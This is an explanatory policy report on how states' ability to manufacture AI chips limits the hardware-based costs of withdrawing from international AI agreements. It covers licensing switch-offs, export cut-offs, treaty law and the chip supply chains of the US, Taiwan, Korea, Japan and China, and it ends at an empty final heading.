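# Domestic Chip Manufacturing as a Limit on Hardware-Based Exit Costs in AI Agreements

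## What is a hardware-based exit cost?

A hardware-based exit cost is a loss that a state would suffer, through its AI chips, if it withdrew from an international AI agreement. The chips it already owns might stop working, or it might stop receiving new ones. Researchers have proposed such arrangements because rival states would give up a possible advantage under a treaty that limits AI development, and each would want some assurance that the others will not leave as soon as leaving benefits them. No agreement in force contains such a mechanism. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation.

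### The chips and where they come from

The relevant chips are accelerators, processors built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. An ordinary processor handles a few streams of instructions at a time, while an accelerator does thousands of multiplications at once. This suits AI models because most of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers. The Nvidia H100, which researchers often use as a unit for measuring computing power, has about 80 billion transistors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer uses for training. It also notes that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them would affect few other chips.

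A fab is a factory that makes chips by building up circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers. A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. Manufacturers label nodes in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm). These labels no longer measure any part of the chip, but a smaller number means denser and usually more efficient circuits. The most advanced nodes depend on EUV lithography, which prints circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light.

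High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips mounted beside the accelerator in the same package. An accelerator can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can deliver data, so without HBM it would be idle a good part of the time.

Very few firms make advanced AI chips or the equipment and memory they require. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists one maker of EUV machines (ASML, in the Netherlands) and three of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. A chip importer is a state that cannot make competitive accelerators and must buy them abroad. A chip producer can make them in useful numbers on its own territory, even if it imports tools, memory or materials. The definition has to allow for these imports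 because, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) notes, no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

### Leaving a treaty and breaking it

International law distinguishes withdrawal, which lawfully ends a state's obligations under a treaty, from breach, which violates obligations that still bind the state. The general rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) identifies the articles relevant to an AI treaty. Article 54 lets a party withdraw under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Article 62 allows withdrawal, in narrow circumstances,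 after a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks a likely case would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

The United States used a withdrawal clause when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. No state has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted a violation. Whether a state has withdrawn from a treaty or is violating it can also be disputed. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States regards North Korea as in violation.

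An exit cost is what a state loses by withdrawing from an agreement. Unlike a penalty for breach, it falls even on a state that follows every rule for leaving. For most treaties, the main exit cost is damage to reputation. Finke assumes, to be cautious, that the parties cannot switch off each other's AI development. He concludes that reputation would then be the main reason to comply, and that only minor material factors would hold the great powers to the agreement. A hardware-based exit cost would add a material loss.

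However, a state may refuse to sign an agreement that would be too damaging to leave. Finke expects governments to want a plausible way out because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. Finke also thinks governments are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty.

Withdrawal clauses usually require notice. Finke proposes four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date. Notice contributes to the warning time, which is the time between the first visible sign that a state is leaving and the point when leaving gives it an advantage.

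### Switch-off and supply cut-off

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or around a chip that reports on, limits or permits the chip's use. An accelerator is governed if it carries the agreement's mechanism and ungoverned if it does not. To create an exit cost on chips that a state already owns, the mechanism would need something like an operating licence, a time-limited cryptographic permission that the chip needs to keep working.

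Ansari describes how this could work in a circuit-level design by the researcher James Petrie. The manufacturer scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs. Every block holds a usage allowance, which falls as the chip computes. To refill it, the block generates a fresh random number, the licensing authority signs a licence for that number with a secret key, and the block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuitry. The random number keeps the owner from reusing a licence. If no new licence arrives, the allowance runs out, the blocks halt the logic they control and the chip becomes useless. Ten thousand blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those in an H100. A milder scheme from the research organisation RAND would let an unlicensed chip keep running at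 1% of its computing performance.

The allowance remaining when the licences stop determines how quickly a switch-off takes effect, but whether it takes effect at all depends on who signs the licences. Aarne and Petrie consider several arrangements, which lead to very different exit costs. If each government licenses the chips on its own territory, a withdrawing government can keep signing and loses nothing. If a signature from any one of several major states is enough, those states can disable a chip only if they all refuse to sign. A small state could then lose the use of its chips, but a major state on the list could still sign for itself. A great power risks losing the use of its chips only if each bloc can veto the other's licences.

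In a supply cut-off, the states that make accelerators, or the machines and materials needed to produce them, stop selling to a state that has left the agreement. This requires no special feature in the chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty includes export controls on AI chips and on the inputs for making them, which would presumably apply to a state that withdrew.

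Governments already restrict chip supply by national law. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes an interim rule that the US Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other places. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if the data centre changes whom it serves. The rule binds owners without switching off their chips, so an owner who ignores it risks punishment but keeps a working machine.

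The two losses also take effect at different speeds. A switch-off immediately removes computing power that the state is using. After a supply cut-off, the state's existing chips keep running, so it loses little at first, but the loss grows as those chips age and other states buy better ones. Proposals use both methods. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include kill-switches, three include licences that the chip checks offline, and three include export controls on AI chips.

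### Verification-based and ruleset-based agreements

Aarne and Petrie describe two forms that a comprehensive agreement could take. In a verification-based agreement, the chips supply evidence of what they have computed but do not prevent violations. If a state breaks the rules or stops supplying evidence, the others retaliate by other means, probably including ceasing to comply themselves. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips will not run forbidden computations. They might, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size unless it passes safety checks. New rules take effect only if all or a large fraction of the member states sign them cryptographically.

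Only a ruleset-based agreement imposes an exit cost through the chips themselves. A state that leaves one keeps chips that still follow the old rules, so it can use them for permitted work but not for what it presumably left to do. After leaving a verification-based agreement, a state can run whatever it likes on its chips, and what it loses depends on how the other states react. For the chips to stop working altogether, an agreement would also need operating licences, which Aarne and Petrie treat as a supplement to either form.

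They also suggest that designers could guarantee a baseline of computation that nobody can withdraw, such as arbitrary work on small clusters with little network bandwidth, or workloads that particular authorities have once approved. The baseline would protect against abuse of the system, but it would also lower the exit cost, because a party that left the agreement would keep it.

Aarne and Petrie judge that a verification-based agreement is likely to be more stable than a ruleset, even though a ruleset is more binding, provided the verification-based agreement addresses the risks that motivated it. When a state abandons a verification-based agreement and the others notice, they can abandon it at once too, so the first to leave gains little. Under a ruleset, a state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions could use its chips freely while its rivals' chips stayed locked.

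### How mature the mechanisms are

Ansari sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms into four tiers: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. The mechanisms most directly relevant to exit costs fall into these tiers as follows:

| Mechanism | What it would contribute | Rating by Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Supply cut-off | Currently deployable |
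| Restrictions on chipmaking equipment | Supply cut-off, one step further back | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection | Evidence of compliance | Currently deployable |
| Location tracking | Finding chips; basis for a regional lock | Near-term in software; research needed for tamper-resistant hardware |
| On-chip metering of computation | Basis for limits and usage allowances | Requires research |
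| Hardware off-switches | Switch-off | Requires research |
| Remote disablement | Switch-off | Requires research; politically speculative |
| Approval by several governments jointly | Keeps any one state from controlling the keys | Speculative |

So states could begin a supply cut-off today, while a switch-off is still being researched. Ansari relies on an earlier estimate by Aarne and colleagues that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that chips with these mechanisms would need another four years to become widespread enough. He puts the total at six to eight years or more. The joint-approval version, which an agreement between great powers would probably require, has no prototype. Open questions include who would manage the keys and what should happen when one signatory does not respond. These ratings are one author's reading of the public literature,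 and Ansari allows that classified or proprietary work may be further along.

Other assessments reach similar conclusions. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that states will be able to circumvent verification devices in or attached to chips until research advances substantially. But they add that whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need relatively little preparation. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

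Location checks are closer to use than most on-chip features. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal, the chip returns an authenticated identity, and the delay shows the chip's maximum distance from the server. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports successful demonstrations on H100s. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would call for location tracking of exported chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a regional lock based on the same principle, in which a chip shuts down if it cannot confirm that it is near an authorised server.

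As a cruder fallback, Koopmanschap and Barten would gather the chips into monitored facilities and cut the power if monitoring leaves doubts. This needs little new technology, but it works only while inspectors have access, and a state that withdraws can expel them.

Chip security also has to be stronger against a withdrawing state. Ansari argues that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces for inspectors to find, as in nuclear inspection. That standard is sensible for a state that wants to appear compliant, but a state that has openly left has no reason to hide tampering, so its exit cost depends on whether it can unlock its chips in bulk. Laboratory attacks must be carried out one chip at a time, and Ansari considers them economically implausible for thousands of chips, even for a capable government. He worries more about a backdoor inserted during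 design or manufacture, which would spread through a whole production run.

Switch-off and supply cut-off both depend on the leaver being unable to get ungoverned chips elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state with its own chip production could gradually leave even a ruleset-based agreement, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) accepts that such an agreement could not bind all its members permanently. How long it would bind a member depends on the replacement time, which is the time a withdrawing state needs to rebuild a given amount of computing power from ungoverned chips. For a chip importer with no other supplier, the replacement time has no obvious limit.

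## Why does the ability to make chips limit the cost of leaving?

A state that loses its governed chips by leaving an agreement has four options. It can do without the lost computing power, buy accelerators from a supplier outside the agreement, defeat the mechanism in the chips it already has, or make chips of its own. It will presumably take whichever option costs it least. The hardware exit cost therefore cannot exceed the cost of the cheapest one:

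hardware exit cost ≤ min(doing without, buying elsewhere, defeating the mechanism, making chips)

Each of these costs includes the money the state spends and the work it cannot do while it waits. The formula uses "less than or equal" because a state can combine options, such as buying some chips abroad and making the rest in its own fabs, and a combination may cost less than any single option. Losses that don't involve chips, such as damage to reputation, are additional.

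Making one way of leaving an agreement harder raises the exit cost only if that way was the least costly. A lock that no laboratory could break would add little to the exit cost of a state that can replace its locked chips within months.

### What each option depends on

The cost of doing without is the value of the lost computing power for as long as the state would have used it. This is the most that the hardware can cost any state, even one with no alternatives. Better algorithms reduce this cost. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest of those rates, a state left with a third of its chips could match its earlier results after one year. But its rivals could apply similar improvements to all of their chips, which is why Aarne and Petrie expect those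 with more computing power to stay ahead. Algorithmic progress would therefore help a state that wants to keep its existing AI services much more than one that left the agreement to win a race.

A country that loses a supplier can buy elsewhere only if someone else is willing to sell. Germany had several willing sellers when Russia cut off its gas in the summer of 2022. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that Germany replaced a large part of the Russian gas with imports from third countries. Before the cut-off, some people had forecast economic collapse. The three economists had predicted substantial but manageable costs, so they were assessing their own forecast.

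The supply of AI chips is far more concentrated than that of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one. The paper also doubts that chip-exporting states would supply a "compute haven" that undercut their own security and regulation. This seems right as long as the exporters stay united. However, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to make shared export controls robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement. A chip producer that had left would be an obvious supplier for an importer that wanted to follow,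 so an importer's exit cost depends partly on other states' fabs.

The cost of defeating the mechanism depends on how well it resists tampering by an owner who has the chips and plenty of time. Aarne and Petrie do not expect the first secure enclosures to be perfectly tamper-proof against someone with unrestricted access, and a state that has openly left the agreement would have that access.

Making chips is usually the slowest option, and the response to existing export controls suggests that buyers try others first. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), buyers in China responded to US controls in the short term by smuggling chips, buying types that the rules did not cover, and renting computing power through the cloud. The paper describes building a separate supply chain as a possible but incredibly challenging longer-term response. The cheapest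 option may therefore change over time. A state might start by smuggling chips and switch to its own fabs once they can produce enough.

### Gradual exit

A ruleset-based agreement should be the hardest form to leave, because no single state can change the rules inside the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a design in which a chip stops operating unless its owner installs a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. A state that could not get its updates signed would lose the use of its governed chips within one interval.

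Aarne and Petrie nevertheless write that a state capable of independent chip production could "gradually exit" such an agreement by resuming production of AI chips without the mechanism. The hardware can't prevent this, because the mechanism controls only the chip that contains it. The agreement has to specify how powerful a chip can be before it must carry the mechanism, and a producer that no longer accepts that threshold can ignore it. Aarne and Petrie conclude that states would have to keep renegotiating the threshold. The requirement to put the mechanism in new chips therefore binds a chip-producing state only while it consents, even if the rules inside existing chips don't depend on its consent.

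The exit is gradual because a fab needs time to make chips in large numbers, and Aarne and Petrie point out that this delay would give other states a chance to react. Those states would probably notice the exit. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a fab for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. A known fab could still switch to ungoverned chips, but to do this on a large scale, a state would have to keep inspectors out or deceive them.

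The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, but a sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of the treaty's executive council, which would consider the risk that the buyer might later withdraw. Scher and colleagues reason that an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, while manufacturing capacity can supply new chips for many years. They are especially concerned that a country might join, build up a chip supply chain and then leave.

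### An invented example

The following three hypothetical states each leave an agreement and immediately lose the use of 1,000,000 accelerators. This number is plausible for a major state because Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI that put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and attribute 1.12 million of them to China.

State A has no fabs. State B can make the equivalent of 200,000 of the lost chips each year, and State C can make the equivalent of 1,000,000. The example assumes that chips never wear out or become obsolete, fab output stays constant, and each state would have kept exactly 1,000,000 chips if it had stayed. Losses are in chip-years, where one chip-year is the work one chip does in a year.

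| Invented state | Fab output per year | Replacement time | Loss over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | No limit | 5 million chip-years |
| B | 200,000 | 5 years | 2.5 million chip-years |
| C | 1,000,000 | 1 year | 0.5 million chip-years |

State A is a million chips short for all five years. State B also starts a million short, but its shortfall shrinks steadily to zero, so it averages 500,000 over the five years. State C's shortfall also averages 500,000, but it lasts only one year.

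In general, a state that loses N chips and makes r chips a year needs N/r years to replace them. Its average shortfall during that time is N/2, so its total loss is N²/(2r). This formula applies only to a state that rebuilds fully. If a state is still short after T years, its loss up to then is NT − rT²/2. A state that made 100,000 chips a year, for instance, would lose 3.75 million chip-years over the five years.

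The five-year cut-off understates State A's losses. After ten years, State A would have lost 10 million chip-years, while the losses of the other two would have stopped growing once they caught up.

The example also shows why the formula at the start of this section takes the minimum over several options. If an outside supplier sold State A 500,000 chips a year, State A would catch up in two years and lose 1 million chip-years. It would then lose less computing power than State B, which has fabs, although it would have to pay the supplier. Domestic production limits the exit cost only when it is the best option or adds to the others.

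### Why the limit is a matter of degree

The loss falls continuously as output rises, and no particular level of production frees a state from the hardware. The first additions to output reduce the loss most. If State B doubled its production to 400,000 chips a year, it would save 1.25 million chip-years. The same extra 200,000 chips a year would save State C only about 83,000 chip-years. Even State C has no replacements on the day it leaves, and if its rivals were advancing quickly, one bad year might deter it.

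A state's exit cost depends on how many chips it loses as well as how many its fabs can make. For a given output, a state that loses twice as many chips takes twice as long to replace them and is short of twice as many on average, so its total loss is four times as large. A state with modest fabs and a very large stock of governed chips could therefore lose more by leaving than a state with the same fabs and fewer governed chips.

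Some of a state's chips may also be outside the mechanism from the start. Aarne and Petrie expect that many recent ungoverned chips would still exist when an agreement began, though they propose registering these chips and retrofitting some. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile computing power in advance. If State B had 500,000 usable ungoverned chips, it would have only half as many to replace, and its loss would fall by three quarters, to 625,000 chip-years. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers state-of-the-art chips hard to stockpile.

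Leaving may become worthwhile before a state has replaced all the computing power it lost. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Suppose a state leaves to train one model that the agreement forbids, and needs 100,000 ungoverned chips to do so. State B could make them in six months and State C in about five weeks. Both would still have far less computing power than before and could serve fewer users, but they could train the model. Estimates of replacement time should therefore use the computing power that the state needs for its purpose, which may be much less than it lost.

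### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the state's own chips are good enough. The example counts output in equivalents of the lost chips, which leaves out any difference in quality. If each of State C's chips did only half the work of a lost one, its million chips a year would replace only 500,000 of the lost chips a year, and its loss would double to 1 million chip-years. It would also need more electricity, space and networking equipment to get the same computing power from weaker chips.

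The fabs must also keep running after the state leaves, which is a strong assumption because no state makes everything that an advanced fab needs. Suppose that other states stopped supplying State C and that its fabs shut down after six months. It would have replaced 500,000 chips by then and would lack the other 500,000 for the remaining four and a half years. It would lose about 2.6 million chip-years over the five years, slightly more than State B, whose much smaller fabs never stopped. The threat of a supply cutoff may therefore matter more to a producer that depends on imports than the lock on its chips does.

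A producer would struggle to replace a missing part of the supply chain quickly. Barnett notes that new semiconductor manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could deliberately distribute the supply chain so that no single state or bloc could make the chips alone. Making chips would then be expensive for everyone, and the hardware could bind states that now count as producers. The arrangement would fail if one of them filled the gaps in its supply chain. Ansari similarly argues that export controls would lose leverage if chip manufacturing became less concentrated.

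Finally, the argument assumes that computing power is what the state values. A government that could replace every chip within a year might still stay because it fears sanctions or believes that the agreement makes it safer. In Aarne and Petrie's game-theoretic model, for example, states can have reason to cooperate because an uncontrolled race might end in catastrophe for both sides. Domestic fabs do not weaken these reasons to stay, so a low hardware exit cost does not by itself mean that the state will leave.

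## What must a state be able to make before it can do without imports?

To do without imports entirely, a state would have to design its own accelerators, fabricate the processors and their memory, package them, build them into servers, and produce the machines and materials required for each step. But a state that has left an agreement does not need every input at once, because a fab stops within hours without some and can run for a year or more without others. The exit cost therefore depends on which inputs the state lacks.

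### From a design to a working server

Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to the notes to a draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book about superintelligent AI. Chip designers draw and check their circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software. Most EDA software comes from Synopsys and Cadence in the United States and from Siemens EDA, the American-based arm of a German group. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, which *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) lists among the key inputs to a chip industry.

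A fab that lost access to this software could keep making chips from finished designs. But a state leaving an agreement might need the software immediately, because its newest designs would contain the agreement's mechanism. Removing the mechanism from a design like Petrie's, which spreads it through the whole chip, would take a substantial redesign. The state could avoid that work by returning to a pre-agreement chip and accepting weaker performance.

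Governments already bargain over chip-design software. In July 2025 the White House stopped requiring licences to export it, in exchange for China lifting a ban on some rare-earth exports (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC says China's rare-earth export restrictions will have limited short-term impact*, 2025).

A state that can design accelerators but not fabricate them must still import them. The Chinese companies Huawei and Biren designed chips that Grunewald and Phenicie judged competitive in some respects with Nvidia's leading chip of the time. Both companies relied on foreign fabs, and US rules cut off that access in October 2022.

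Fabrication takes hundreds of machines. ASML's EUV machines print the finest patterns, while others deposit thin films, etch them, clean the wafer and measure the result. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead most of these other categories. If a state can no longer buy machines, its existing fabs can keep running, but it cannot expand them or equip new ones.

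Losing spare parts and the manufacturers' service engineers would do more damage to a running fab. Machines would stop working one by one as parts wore out, and the operators would probably strip some to repair others. How fast output fell would depend on the stock of parts and on how much maintenance the fab's own staff could do. EUV machines would probably be the hardest to keep running, because ASML has no competitor that makes compatible parts.

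Wafers and chemicals could run out sooner, since a fab consumes them continuously. The two largest makers of silicon wafers, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, are Japanese. Japanese firms also lead in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines expose. A fab can store wafers for a long time, but some photoresists keep for only months.

An interruption in the gas supply does damage within hours. In the third quarter of 2025, a power cut at a gas supplier for TSMC's Arizona site halted the site's production for several hours, and TSMC scrapped several thousand wafers, according to market reports relayed in MForum.ru's *Микроэлектроника* (2026). That interruption was accidental. If a supplier cut off the gas deliberately, the fab would stay shut until it found another source.

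TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Most AI chips use versions of its 5 nm process. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that only two or three plants support this process. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are TSMC's nearest rivals.

Micron, the only American maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), has around 15% of the market, according to the Korean newspaper report *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중”* (Kim, 2026). SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, have the other 85% or so. Their lead is smaller in DRAM, the broader category of working memory that includes HBM. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 38% of DRAM revenue, SK Hynix 29%, Micron 21% and the Chinese company CXMT 9%, according to *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (The Korea Times, 2026).

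Advanced packaging then combines the parts, which in an Nvidia H100 are one large processor die and six HBM stacks, or five in some versions. TSMC calls its main packaging method CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. In October 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that the company still could not fully meet demand for CoWoS even though it adds a lot of capacity every year, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026).

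If HBM or packaging stops, the fab can keep making processors, but nobody can turn them into accelerators. For a chip with six memory stacks, a state's yearly output therefore has an upper limit:

accelerators per year ≤ min(working processor dies, HBM stacks ÷ 6, packaging capacity)

The formula counts only working dies because some dies always come out of the fab defective. Suppose State C, from the invented example, can fabricate 1,000,000 working dies a year but can get only 1,200,000 HBM stacks. It can then finish only 200,000 accelerators a year, no more than State B, and its replacement time rises from one year to five.

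Manufacturers then build the accelerators into servers, typically four to eight in each, along with an ordinary processor, more memory, networking equipment, storage and cooling. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble a large part of the world's AI servers. A withdrawing state could probably take over this step faster than the others, although a shortage of fast networking parts might delay it.

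### Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands

Taiwan has TSMC's most advanced fabs, most of the world's advanced packaging and the leading server makers. TSMC is still building mainly at home. Thirteen of the nearly 20 chipmaking and packaging facilities it has in development are in Taiwan, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). But Taiwan has to import its EUV machines and most of its design software. Its memory comes partly from Micron, an American company that has plants in Taiwan and expects a new one at Tongluo to start shipping in mid-2027.

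South Korea may be the state best placed to finish an accelerator from domestic components, because Samsung makes both advanced logic and HBM. But TSMC makes around 90% of advanced logic, so South Korea could probably supply memory for many more accelerators than it could make processors for. It also depends on ASML for EUV machines.

Japan and the Netherlands make things that every advanced fab needs, but they import their accelerators. Both restricted exports of key chipmaking equipment in 2023, and Japan's rules also cover some materials. Japan is now acquiring advanced fabrication. TSMC plans to start 3 nm production at its second Japanese fab in 2028, and Rapidus, a domestic company, is developing a 2 nm process.

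If the Netherlands or Japan left an agreement, it would lose its supply of accelerators, like any other importer. But it could respond by withholding tools or materials, so the remaining members might hesitate to cut it off.

### What the United States makes at home

TSMC has made most American-designed accelerators in Taiwan, but its site in Phoenix, Arizona, is beginning to change this. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the first fab there, which uses a 4 nm process, is increasing production and contributing to profits. TSMC has finished building the second fab and plans to start high-volume production there in the third quarter of 2027. It plans to start moving equipment into the third in September 2027, and by July 2026 it was preparing the site for a fourth.

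President Trump is due to speak at the groundbreaking for a fifth phase of TSMC's Arizona expansion on 4 December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026). TSMC has pledged $265 billion in total, and its Arizona customers include Nvidia and AMD. Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC's Arizona Expansion* reports that the US government has contributed $6.6 billion in grants and offered up to $5 billion in loans, and that a total of 12 fabs and packaging plants are planned.

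Most of this capacity does not exist yet. The Arizona site has one fab in volume production, at 4 nm, while TSMC's fabs in Taiwan have been mass-producing 2 nm chips since late 2025. The market reports relayed by MForum.ru in January claimed that 12 Arizona facilities would bring TSMC's US capacity roughly level with its capacity in Taiwan, but that seems doubtful given how much TSMC is building in Taiwan.

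Packaging is a more immediate problem. In April 2026 TSMC was still sending a considerable part of its Arizona output to Taiwan for packaging, according to Jung's *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축”*, a Korean article relaying a Reuters interview with a TSMC executive. An accelerator processor made in Arizona may therefore cross the Pacific twice before an American data centre can use it.

TSMC aims to offer CoWoS in Arizona before 2029. The American packaging company Amkor plans to open a plant there in early 2028. In June 2026 the two companies signed a ten-year agreement to expand advanced packaging in the state, as Chen (2026) reports in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*.

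Intel is the main American-owned alternative. In October 2025 it announced that its newest Arizona fab was operating, using a process called 18A that Intel places in the 2 nm class. It also has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico. But accelerator designers would have to adapt the designs they now send TSMC to Intel's process and packaging and then test them, which would delay the first chips. Wei says that all AI customers currently work with TSMC.

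Samsung is building an advanced logic fab in Taylor, Texas, and in July 2025 it won a contract to make AI chips there for Tesla. The fab would give the United States another source of processors, but a foreign company would again own it.

Domestic HBM production is further off. Micron is American, but the new HBM capacity Kim describes is in Taiwan and Singapore. In 2025 Micron said its first new fab in Idaho would begin producing in 2027 and that the company would later bring HBM packaging to the United States. SK Hynix announced in 2024 that it would package HBM in Indiana from 2028, using memory dies from its Korean fabs.

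If foreign suppliers stopped delivering now, the United States could fabricate many accelerator processors but complete few accelerators. Planned packaging plants should narrow this gap from 2028, after which high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would probably become the tighter limit on production.

### Chinese rare earths, gallium and germanium

The United States and its allies depend on China for several minerals and for magnets. China accounts for about 70% of rare-earth mining, 90% of refining and 95% of finished permanent magnets, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC is seeking chipmaking equipment that doesn't contain Chinese rare-earth magnets* (2026).

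A fab needs rare earths mainly for the magnets in its machinery's motors. Few of the elements China has restricted seem to go into the chips themselves. When China extended its controls to more elements in October 2025, Taiwan's government said that TSMC did not use the added elements in wafer production, as TechSpot reports in *Taiwan says China's latest rare earth export controls won't hurt its chip industry*.

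A cut-off would therefore mainly affect repairs, replacement parts and new equipment. A TSMC executive said in 2025 that the company had one to two years of rare-earth supplies. A stock of that size would cover the year State C needs to replace its chips. It would give less protection to a state that still had to build fabs, because the makers of its new tools would need magnets too.

TSMC has begun asking its suppliers about motors without rare earths, according to The Standard's *TSMC seeks factory-equipment alternatives to thwart China's rare earths grip, sources say* (2026). Such motors exist, but they can be larger, less efficient or less precise. Taiwan plans a pilot line that could meet about half of its rare-earth demand within three years.

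China also produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and more germanium than any other country, according to *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026). Accelerator circuits are made mainly of silicon. Manufacturers use gallium in power electronics and radio components, and germanium in infrared optics, optical fibre and some specialised chips, according to *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (Tom's Hardware, 2025). A shortage of either would probably affect the equipment around accelerators more than the accelerators themselves.

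As of late November 2026, China's controls are partly in force and partly on hold:

- Since April 2025, exporters have needed case-by-case licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. This rule is in force.
- In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, which extended to foreign products with more than 0.1% Chinese rare earths. It has suspended them until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).
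- China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States dates from December 2024. China has suspended it until 27 January 2027, but exporters still need licences and may not sell to US military users, as VOA explains in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

The licensing system remains, so Beijing could slow deliveries without announcing a new ban. The Straits Times credits Chinese export controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. China could apply the same pressure if the United States left an AI agreement. In February 2026, Washington announced plans for a $12 billion stockpile of critical minerals, which would weaken that pressure until it ran out.

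### Hosting a fab and controlling one

A state that hosts a foreign-owned fab has the building, the machines and legal authority over them. It could forbid chip exports, reserve the chips for national use or seize the plant. But the fab also depends on things the host may be unable to seize, such as experienced engineers, supply contracts and the owner's research on the next process. Grunewald and Phenicie emphasise that running a fab takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire over years of practice.

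TSMC insists on operating its own plants. It has discussed using part of Terafab, a chip complex that Elon Musk plans to build in Texas. Wei said that TSMC would have to run any plant it used there, but he was open to different ownership structures. Musk disagreed, writing that "we will build and run the fab", as Boston 25 News reports in *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*. Musk hopes to begin volume production in the second half of 2028 but concedes that the schedule is very uncertain.

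Whether a state controls the fabs it hosts affects its exit costs only if their owner or the owner's government opposes the withdrawal. If the United States left an agreement and Taiwan also left or kept cooperating, TSMC's Arizona fabs would be as useful to the United States as American-owned ones. If Taiwan stayed in and enforced the agreement, TSMC might have to withdraw its Taiwanese engineers and stop sending process updates. American staff could perhaps keep the existing process running, but they would struggle to introduce the next one. Taiwan would have reason to be cautious about enforcement, though, because TSMC relies on American customers, tools and design software.

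### Does any state have a complete supply chain?

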